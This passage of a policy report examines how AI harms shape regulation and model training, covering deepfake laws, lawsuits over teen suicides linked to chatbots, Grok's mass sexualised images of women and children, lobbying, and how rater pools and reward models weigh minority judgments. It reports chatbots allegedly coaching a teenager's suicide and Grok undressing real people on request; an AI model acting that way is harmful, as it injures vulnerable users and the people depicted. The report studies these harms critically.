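|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

On site A, the difference adds up to about 17,000 extra posts in 23 weeks. Of 1,000 sampled opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, and most of these requests seemed to be about private people, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

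Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure moved activity elsewhere without reducing it. There is good evidence that these sites stayed active, but much weaker evidence that the vote or the closure caused the increase. AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would raise activity in a deepfake section but not in ordinary pornography. This fits site B, where posts rose clearly only in the "AI-generated" category, which may also include pictures of invented people. On site A, the rise began in mid-March, weeks before the vote, and 4chan was offline for much of late April.

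The data also end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove reported pictures, so the study can't show whether the removal process works. Berry's year of waiting for Snapchat inspired that part of the law more than any other.

### Bereaved parents and chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after months of talking to one of its chatbots. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their 16-year-old son, Adam, in planning his suicide.

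Company rules changed soon afterwards. In September, OpenAI announced controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, and Meta changed how its chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, according to Fortune (2025). Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee the same month. In October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, despite protests from some of its young users.

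The timing suggests the parents had an effect, but doesn't show how. A lawsuit threatens a company with damages and the release of internal documents. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described some companies' new rules as a possible attempt to ward off federal regulation. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others on undisclosed terms, according to Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026). Settling can help a family, but it also means no court rules on what a chatbot company owes children.

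California's parents at first got a weaker law than they wanted. The Raines supported AB 1064, a bill that would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 243 instead, as Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. That law requires companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

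According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after child safety advocates and others objected to the measure itself and to its bypassing the legislature. Legislators used its framework for two new bills. The July 2026 version of SB 1119 would by default limit children to an hour per conversation and two hours a day. It would also require independent audits and let families sue for harm.

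Newsom signed a set of child safety bills that September, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The California State Senate calls the chatbot legislation "Adam's Law". A year after the veto, the parents had won much more. However, the July bill set conditions for offering chatbots to children, while AB 1064 would have kept the riskiest ones off the market.

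Twelve states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). In New York, Common Sense Media brought dozens of parents and allied groups to the state capital to lobby for two days, and thanked Maria Raine for speaking out. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Ortutay describes as industry-supported, warns of a "moral panic". In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose argues that blanket bans and age checks could cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards.

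Congress moved more slowly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House passed a children's online safety package in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, but left out a duty of care that several senators consider essential. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

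### What made X restrict Grok?

Users on X can ask Grok to alter a photograph, and its account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children. On 31 December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns both Grok and X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

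Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children and put the total at about three million. It classified people in swimwear as sexualised, so neither total counts only nude pictures. The group also estimated that Grok had made 23,000 sexualised images of children, based on 101 in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,500 to 27,500.

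Women protested on X itself. On 5 January, one wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself. The next day, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. Musk's response put the blame on users and left the feature running. He warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences", as Masnick (2026) recounts in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

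On 8 January, X limited Grok's image-making to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. The British government also said it would bring into force a new offence of creating such images. Two days later, X said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

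Government pressure explains this sequence better than the women's complaints, because X had received complaints for days before it restricted anything. The limits applied to Grok's public account, while its app and website still let people make sexual images in private. That fits a company responding to visible damage more than one trying to protect the women pictured. But advertisers and app stores may also have applied pressure, and xAI didn't answer reporters' questions about its reasons.

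The women were still heard indirectly. Grok posted its pictures in public, so journalists and campaigners could count them, and regulators had evidence without waiting for each victim to report. Most undressing apps leave no public record. A British poll during the scandal found large majorities in favour of criminal penalties, and the EU's later ban on undressing apps went further than X's own measures.

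xAI has since resisted some of the new laws. In July 2026, it sued to block Minnesota's ban on undressing technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such apps but thinks the company is probably right that the law is too broad.

### What developers can bring to bear

Companies employ people full-time to influence legislation. Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI $1.76 million, up from $260,000 a year earlier. These figures cover all of the companies' federal lobbying, so only part of Meta's total concerned AI. A bereaved parent, by contrast, usually has to rely on a lawyer, an advocacy group and a sympathetic politician.

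Much of this influence is on how rules are worded. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to word state safety rules to exempt some of their main products. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, reports in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that parents and advocates in Colorado said Google's lobbyists had written a chatbot bill.

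Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that advocates object to bills that protect children only when a company knows their age. Arizona's version limited certain duties to an "account holder who is a minor", so those duties would not protect a 13-year-old who used a free chatbot without an account.

Teenagers and their families helped put deepfakes on the agenda, but companies also influenced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which they supported. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode told Chow that companies accepted it partly because it did not change Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most civil claims over what users post. The FTC enforces the Act's removal requirement, and victims gain no new right to sue a platform.

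Developers can also influence which harms get attention. An analysis in Tech Policy Press argues that Google's AI governance plan does this by proposing a special regulator for the dangers of the most advanced models, while leaving more familiar harms largely to existing law. If a faulty model stopped a woman's benefits, for example, her case would be left largely to existing law.

Election spending has been less reliable. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly in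 that month's midterms and that groups favouring safety had done well. It added that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result may be a poor guide to what the money could achieve in a closer contest over AI.

Companies can also influence AI rules through advisory and standards bodies. When the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board in 2024, ten of its 22 members ran technology companies and three ran civil rights or civil liberties groups. The Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025. In Europe, a committee called JTC 21 writes the technical standards that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members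 worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups.

This imbalance arises partly because writing standards takes technical knowledge and many unpaid hours. But the work also involves judgments about people. A standard for testing bias may have to specify how large a difference in error rates between Black and white people is acceptable, and the people affected by those errors seldom take part in writing it.

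### Do named victims get better rules?

AI rules might focus on harms whose victims people can name and sympathise with. Psychologists call this tendency to favour specific victims the identifiable victim effect. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it. Participants donated $2.38 on average after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger.

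Later research suggests that the effect is small at best. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found a correlation of 0.05 between having an identified victim and people's willingness to help. A larger repeat of the 2007 experiment, published in 2023, found no effect. Named victims could still matter in politics for other reasons. A mother can ring a senator, testify at a hearing and appear on television to describe what happened, which people can't do if they don't know that a system has harmed them.

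By contrast, only 18% of the British public had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits. If a model flags a claimant, she may notice only that her payment is late. She has no picture to show a reporter and may never learn that software was involved.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 tightened the rules on a harm with recognisable victims by making it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Act also relaxed the restrictions on significant decisions made entirely by machine, whose victims are hard to find, though it kept a right to ask for human review.

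That fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a rival explanation. Hardly anyone defends sexual deepfakes, so a politician loses little by banning them. More than 120 organisations, along with law enforcement and technology leaders, endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to NCOSE's *U.S. House Must Pass TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Brown points out that even the Act's critics weren't defending the images. Automated decisions, by contrast, can save governments and companies money, which gives them a reason to oppose limits.

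Comparing four cases helps to separate the two explanations.

| Harm | Named victims? | Who stood to lose from strict rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, US | Yes | Few openly, though platforms feared lawsuits | Near-unanimous federal law |
| Chatbots and children, US | Yes | Chatbot companies | State laws, some weaker than parents wanted, and a divided Congress |
| False facial recognition matches, US | Yes | Police | No comparable federal law when the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed |
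| Automated welfare decisions, UK | Few | Government departments | Looser limits on automated decisions |

Facial recognition is the hardest case for the hypothesis. Americans jailed after false matches were identifiable people with sympathetic stories, yet their cases hadn't led to a federal law like the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Race may be part of the reason, since most of those known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, but police forces also had a strong interest in keeping the technology.

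A lack of opposition can't be the whole explanation either. By 2023, 48 states had laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and hardly anyone defended the practice. Yet Congress repeatedly failed to make it a federal crime, even though Franks had drafted a model law ten years earlier. Congress acted after Berry, Mani and others had spoken publicly as victims, and after Cruz and Melania Trump had taken up the issue. Named victims may therefore matter most for getting an issue onto a crowded agenda, while the strength of the opposition has more influence on what the law requires.

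Four hand-picked cases can't prove this. A better test would be to record, for several hundred AI bills, whether named victims had testified, how much affected companies had spent on lobbying, and how the text changed before the final vote. If testimony predicted which bills reached a vote, and lobbying predicted which lost their strictest clauses, both explanations would be partly right.

The victims of hidden harms can also become publicly known eventually. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to send unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Jennifer Miller and Kathleen Madgwick, whose sons had killed themselves after being pursued for debts under the scheme, gave evidence to a royal commission. By then the government had abandoned the scheme, after a legal challenge by one of the people it had wrongly billed.

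## Whose judgments of harm do AI models learn?

Laws cover only some of what an AI model will do. The developer settles most of the rest in training, through written rules and the judgments of raters, who compare or score the model's answers. The rules usually determine what a model refuses outright, while raters have more influence in cases the rules don't settle. Few datasets record whether a rater has been the target of abuse. One large study that recorded this found that targets judged more online comments to be toxic, while people who had seen others attacked judged fewer to be toxic.

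### How a judgment becomes a refusal

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a cruel poem about a colleague, to read aloud at her leaving party. The chatbot could write it, or it could decline and offer a kinder one. Developers commonly shape that choice in four steps:

1. The developer writes rules for the model, which might say that it should not help users humiliate people.
2. Raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, often following guidelines based on those rules. Their choices are the preference data.
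3. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

share of raters who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

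Equal scores mean raters split evenly, and a wider gap means a larger majority. The formula treats all raters as if they shared one set of scores and differed only by chance. It therefore cannot distinguish a minority's settled view from a few careless mistakes.

One shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In another, Anthropic's original "constitutional AI" method of 2022, people judged which answers were more helpful, but an AI model applying written principles judged which were less harmful.

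Developers also choose the raters. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 contractors and preferred candidates who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive. This made it less likely to hire someone who saw harm where the researchers saw none.

### Does being attacked change what people call toxic?

The best evidence that experience matters comes from ratings of social media comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), 17,280 Americans rated sets of 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Of these participants, 29% said they had been targets of toxic content and 77% said they had witnessed it.

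The researchers estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the others constant. The last column of the table illustrates these odds with an example in which the comparison group calls 20% of comments toxic. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Characteristic | Odds, relative to comparison group | Share called toxic, if comparison group calls 20% toxic |
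|---|---|---|
| Has been a target | 1.48 | 27% |
| Has witnessed attacks on others | 0.78 | 16% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Ethnic minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Woman | 0.95* | 19% |
| Parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Finds religion very important | 1.84 | 32% |

Being a target of abuse and witnessing it are thus linked to opposite judgments of harm. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with other people under attack, while witnesses become desensitised or compare each new comment with worse ones. Witnesses may also have been more tolerant to begin with, since people easily upset by insults are unlikely to spend much time on 4chan.

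Most targets have presumably also seen other people attacked. In the researchers' model the two effects multiply, and 1.48 × 0.78 is about 1.16. A person with both experiences would call about 22% of comments toxic, compared with 20% for someone with neither and 16% for someone who had only witnessed attacks. Targets therefore differ clearly from people who have only witnessed attacks, but very little from people with neither experience.

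The study can't show that being attacked changed anyone's judgment. Kumar and colleagues asked about past experience after the rating task, and someone who had just marked a dozen comments as toxic may have been more likely to count an old insult as an attack. People who define toxicity broadly will also tend to report more of it in their own lives.

Calling a comment toxic is also different from wanting it removed. Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. When they did not want to see a comment, they thought nobody should see it 70% of the time. Thirty percent of participants would never remove any comment. The published comparison of targets with other people covers only toxicity ratings, so targets may see more harm without wanting more comments removed.

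### Gender and ethnicity in place of experience

Later studies of AI safety mostly record raters' demographics and leave out their experiences. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain that they used demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. In their main dataset, 104 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

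In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. The 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration. A majority vote of the White raters alone would not have flagged the reply as unsafe.

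Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. Women rated more conversations as unsafe than men did among White and South Asian raters, but fewer among East Asian raters. A developer who added women to the panel could therefore make it stricter or more lenient, depending on their ethnicity.

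Ratings of images show small but more consistent gaps between demographic groups. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each rater judged about 50 AI images and their prompts, from a set of 1,000 that the researchers chose partly because trained safety raters had disagreed about them. The researchers estimated the probability that a rater from one group would give a higher harm score than a rater from another, with 0.5 meaning no difference.

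| Comparison | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The gaps are wider for harm to oneself, perhaps because people react to images that demean their own group. But women's greater concern in image-rating tasks may be fairly general, as it was in the online harassment survey by Im and colleagues. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a related study of image raters, women's harm scores stayed higher than men's by almost the same amount after the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related images.

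Small differences can still change which images pass a safety check. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images involving bias, panels made up only of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

Results for text are less consistent. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did (the figure appears to be a difference in odds). Black and White raters didn't differ significantly on toxicity, though Black raters found the answers more emotionally aware. Kumar and colleagues had found no gender difference in toxicity ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for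 Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) estimated women's harm ratings to be 0.08 points above men's (range −0.07 to 0.23) in a model that also included cultural values.

### How much disagreement do groups explain?

Most disagreement between raters is between people of the same gender or ethnicity. In the study by Ali and colleagues, raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Agreement on toxicity ratings was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

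Rastogi and colleagues divided how much each group's members agreed with one another by how much they agreed with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters, so members of these groups agreed only slightly more with one another than with outsiders. It reached about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. People in narrower groups may share more experiences, but a panel needs many more people to include enough from each group.

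Homan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the DICES data. Knowing only which person gave a rating and which conversation they rated explained about 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding gender, ethnicity, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to about 60%. The increase is small partly because each rater's general strictness already includes any difference between groups. The added factors explained 28% by themselves, but the phase of data collection was associated with the largest differences in ratings, so group membership must explain considerably less.

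Kumar and colleagues tested whether knowing a person's demographic group would help a filter predict what that person wanted to avoid. They looked for the best cut-off score on Perspective, a Google tool that rates comments for toxicity. A single cut-off for everybody was right 37% of the time, and individual cut-offs were right 68%. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups improved accuracy by at most about a fifth. Using one cut-off for LGBTQ+ people and another for everyone else brought no improvement, although LGBTQ+ people gave clearly stricter ratings.

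The gain from individual cut-offs is probably overstated. The researchers seem to have chosen each cut-off using the same 20 comments they tested it on. They also gave people who wanted to hide nothing a filter that hid nothing, which was almost certain to match their choices. Even so, the weak results for groups suggest that gender or ethnicity is a poor substitute for asking raters what has happened to them.

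### What pooling does to a small group

Suppose 5% of the people rating the two replies to the request for a poem have been targets of bullying at work. Of these exposed raters, 20% prefer the permissive answer, the one that supplies the poem. Among the other 95%, 60% prefer it. The share of the whole pool that prefers it is

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.58.

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices would score the permissive answer higher by

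ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32.

Without the exposed raters, the gap would have been ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. Including them has narrowed it without changing which answer wins. To bring the pool to an even split, they would need a weight w such that

0.60(1 − w) + 0.20w = 0.50,

which makes w equal to 25%, five times their share. Each exposed rater's choice would have to count about 6.3 times as much as anybody else's.

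Training can turn this modest majority into near-uniform behaviour. In a common version of the fourth step, the best possible result for the chatbot is

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for changing. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 25 to 1. It would write the poem 96% of the time, although 42% of raters preferred that it didn't.

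Comparisons also lose the intensity of harm. Out of 100 raters, 58 prefer the permissive answer, 38 unexposed raters prefer the refusal, and so do four exposed ones. Suppose that getting the preferred answer is worth one unit to everyone except those four, to whom it is worth x. The permissive answer then does more good overall only if

58 > 38 + 4x,

that is, if x is below 5. If the poem reminds those four people of months of bullying, x might be 20. The reward model would receive the same 58 choices against 42 either way.

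Real preference data show a similar problem. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score the replies. The researchers then simulated letting panels of 100 participants choose one model for everyone. In the American data, all-white panels chose models that suited the population as a whole better than representative panels' choices did, but suited people who weren't white less well. The most popular model was the first choice of only about 45% of Americans who compared it with three others.

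The PRISM participants gave their age, gender, religion and ethnicity, and described their values, their use of AI and how they wanted a model to behave. They were not asked whether they had been harmed. Researchers could therefore use their answers to compare women with men, but not to compare people who have been targets of online abuse with people who haven't.

### Keeping minority judgments in the data

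Developers often use a majority vote to reduce several ratings of an answer to one verdict, which can further reduce a small group's influence. If five people from the pool above judged each request and the developer kept only the majority's choice, the permissive answer would win about 65% of the time instead of 58%.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement in toxicity ratings. They trained seven models on each version of the ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

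| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which raters agreed completely | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though it also left only one rating per answer. This suggests that majority voting itself discards useful information, and that the gain from keeping every rating didn't come only from having more training data.

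The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, gave all these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who have been harassed would find the answers less harmful.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites the study by Ali and colleagues in arguing that majority votes can mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. The argument is plausible, but Ali and colleagues recorded gender, ethnicity, age and politics rather than exposure to harm.

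Several methods model groups or individuals separately. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how each rater would judge a comment. The developer then chooses a "jury", for example six women and six men, and uses its predicted verdict. In a test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of decisions. The researchers used Kumar and colleagues' ratings, so a developer could in principle fill a jury with people who had been targets of abuse. But the model may predict badly for groups with few members in the data.

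Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a stronger protection for minorities in 2024. Their method fits a reward model for each group and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. It improved results for minority groups by more than 33% without worsening results for the majority. However, the groups in the tests were artificial and differed over matters such as how concise an answer should be, where a compromise is fairly easy. A chatbot can't compromise in that way over the cruel poem, because it must either write it or refuse. In the pooling example, this method would probably let the exposed 5% decide.

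Another option is to learn the whole spread of scores an answer might deserve instead of one average. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this made a reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety training. A developer can then avoid answers that some people would rate very badly, even if the average is good. But a developer who sets the cut-off at the tenth percentile of scores will still miss objections from a smaller group, such as four people in 100 who find an answer intolerable.

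A developer could also avoid pooling by fitting a model to each user. *PRISM-X* (2026), which experiments with this approach, notes that few datasets have the features it requires. Personal models may help someone who doesn't want to read insults, but they offer little protection when the user wants to harm somebody else. The colleague in the poem isn't the user, so her preferences would not affect the answer.

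### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also ask the public which rules a model should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans. In the experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), participants proposed statements and voted on one another's using Polis, an online platform. The organisers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model to follow it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on language and mathematics.

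Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote. To measure a statement's support across these groups, the organisers in effect multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

support = (share of group 1) × (share of group 2).

Multiplying the groups' levels of support gives a score of 0.18 for a statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other, and 0.36 for one with 60% in both. This scoring protects a minority whose members vote differently from everyone else on many subjects, but not people targeted by sexual deepfakes if they vote like their neighbours on everything else, because Polis would place them in the larger groups. Organisers balanced the participants by age, gender, income and region, none of which shows who has been harmed.

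OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports an early pilot in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. High overall agreement is weak evidence that a rule suits the people most exposed to harm, because if they were 5% of respondents and all rejected the rule, it could still have 95% support.

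Organisers can ask participants to think about people unlike themselves. In *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), 295 Americans imagined uses of AI and wrote down who would suffer most if each use went wrong or if nobody developed it. Their views on whether to develop a use depended more on what they thought would happen without it than on what they thought would happen with it. These answers show what risks people perceive, often for others, and participants may not think of harms that victims know well.

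Larger surveys give a better picture of how much the public values built-in limits. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans in March 2024. Respondents rated, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very), how important four features were when they chose an AI service.

| Feature | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
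| Accurate and reliable results | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.43 | 4.55 |

Women rated measures against harmful content 0.51 points higher than men did. The gap was wider in the United States, where the results imply about 0.7 points, than in Germany, where they imply about 0.3. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch see this as support for the idea that women want more protection because they are more exposed to online abuse, but they did not ask respondents whether they had experienced any.

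AI use was associated with more support for all four features, including safety measures. This fits the American surveys in which most heavy users wanted more regulation. People who valued free speech more also gave safety measures slightly higher ratings, perhaps because they don't regard a chatbot's output as anyone's speech.

But developers can't learn from the survey what a model should refuse, because nearly everybody can support preventing "harmful content" while disagreeing about whether a cruel poem, a swimwear picture or a joke about religion is harmful. To find out what people want refused, researchers would have to show them particular requests and ask whether the model should comply.

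### Company rules and raters' choices

Company rules probably influence outright refusals more than raters' personal preferences do. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues gave lower scores to answers in which a model declined to engage. Models trained only to please such people would have refused less. But raters who work from company guidelines can reward a refusal they would find annoying as users.

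Guidelines can also fail to cover some harms. Rastogi and colleagues compared their diverse raters with raters trained in safety policy. The trained raters missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful, but did better on sexual and violent images. The researchers had no information about the trained raters' backgrounds, so the difference could come from the policy or from the raters' own experiences.

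Developers can also train models on the rules without using raters. OpenAI has taught its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and used another model with access to those policies to grade their answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Changing one sentence in such a document can affect millions of conversations, whereas one rater contributes a tiny part of the preference data.

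The October 2026 version of the Spec lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A user's instructions are usually the clearest sign of what the model should do. When an answer harms someone, that person is often not the user, so their protection depends mainly on the boundaries and on how the model weighs harm against the user's wishes.

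Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, also relies heavily on the model's judgment. Its short list of absolute prohibitions includes material depicting child sexual abuse but not sexual deepfakes of adults. For less clear cases, it suggests that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same request and choose the best response to them all. It says some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to hurt others.

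That reasoning includes severity, which a count of raters' choices can't measure. If 999 people want a harmless joke and one wants to drive a colleague out of her job, a written rule can give the one case more weight because the damage is greater. But the developer's staff have to estimate both the number of malicious users and the damage they do, and may be wrong about either.

Raters still matter when the rules call for judgment. Under both documents, the model must decide how harsh a joke can be or when a request for a colleague's address is suspicious, and it can learn to make these decisions from examples that raters have judged. As developers replace detailed instructions with broad values, the people who supply or check these examples may gain influence.

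Victims could contribute to the rules as well as the ratings. Anthropic said it had consulted outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology about its constitution. But victims know other things, such as how abuse begins. The man whose blackmailer turned a shirtless Facebook photo into a nude could point out that a rule against editing sexual pictures would not have covered his photo, because the original was not sexual.

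## Should the people most exposed have more say?

Victims can point out gaps in a developer's rules without having more say over those rules than anyone else. Whether they should have more say is a moral question, so opinion surveys can't settle it. Philosophers have debated it mostly without AI in mind.

### Power in proportion to stakes

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argued that this includes far more people than it first seems to. Who is actually affected depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes. Goodin would avoid this circularity by giving a vote to everyone the decision might possibly affect. For an image model that anyone can use, that means almost everybody with a photograph online.

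The all-subjected principle, a narrower rival to the all-affected principle, gives a vote only to people who must obey the rule. For a rule about an image model, it would give a vote to the users but not to the people in the pictures. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that it needs the all-affected principle as a supplement.

Having a vote doesn't give a victim a larger one, however. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue for that further step:

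1. Everyone deserves equal respect and as much control as possible over their own life.
2. If one person has far more at stake than the rest, equal votes let people who hardly care overrule her.
3. Power should therefore be proportional to stakes.

A person's stake here means how much the choice would affect how well their life goes, so strong feelings alone don't entitle anyone to extra votes. On this view, equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal.

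In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail two to one if votes count equally, but pass if votes are weighted by stakes, so everyone gets what matters most to them.

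Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a more general result. For a choice between options A and B, they set each person's voting weight at

weight = |f(interests under A) − f(interests under B)|,

where f can give extra importance to people who are worse off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winner is always the option with the higher total of f. The vote is still necessary, because officials may know roughly how much is at stake for someone without knowing which option she prefers.

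Another reason to give weight to the people in the pictures is that they may not be customers. A woman whose classmate uploads her photograph can't pressure the company by leaving, whereas a user who dislikes a cautious image editor can switch to another. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that leaving can be a real form of power in a large market.

### What victims know

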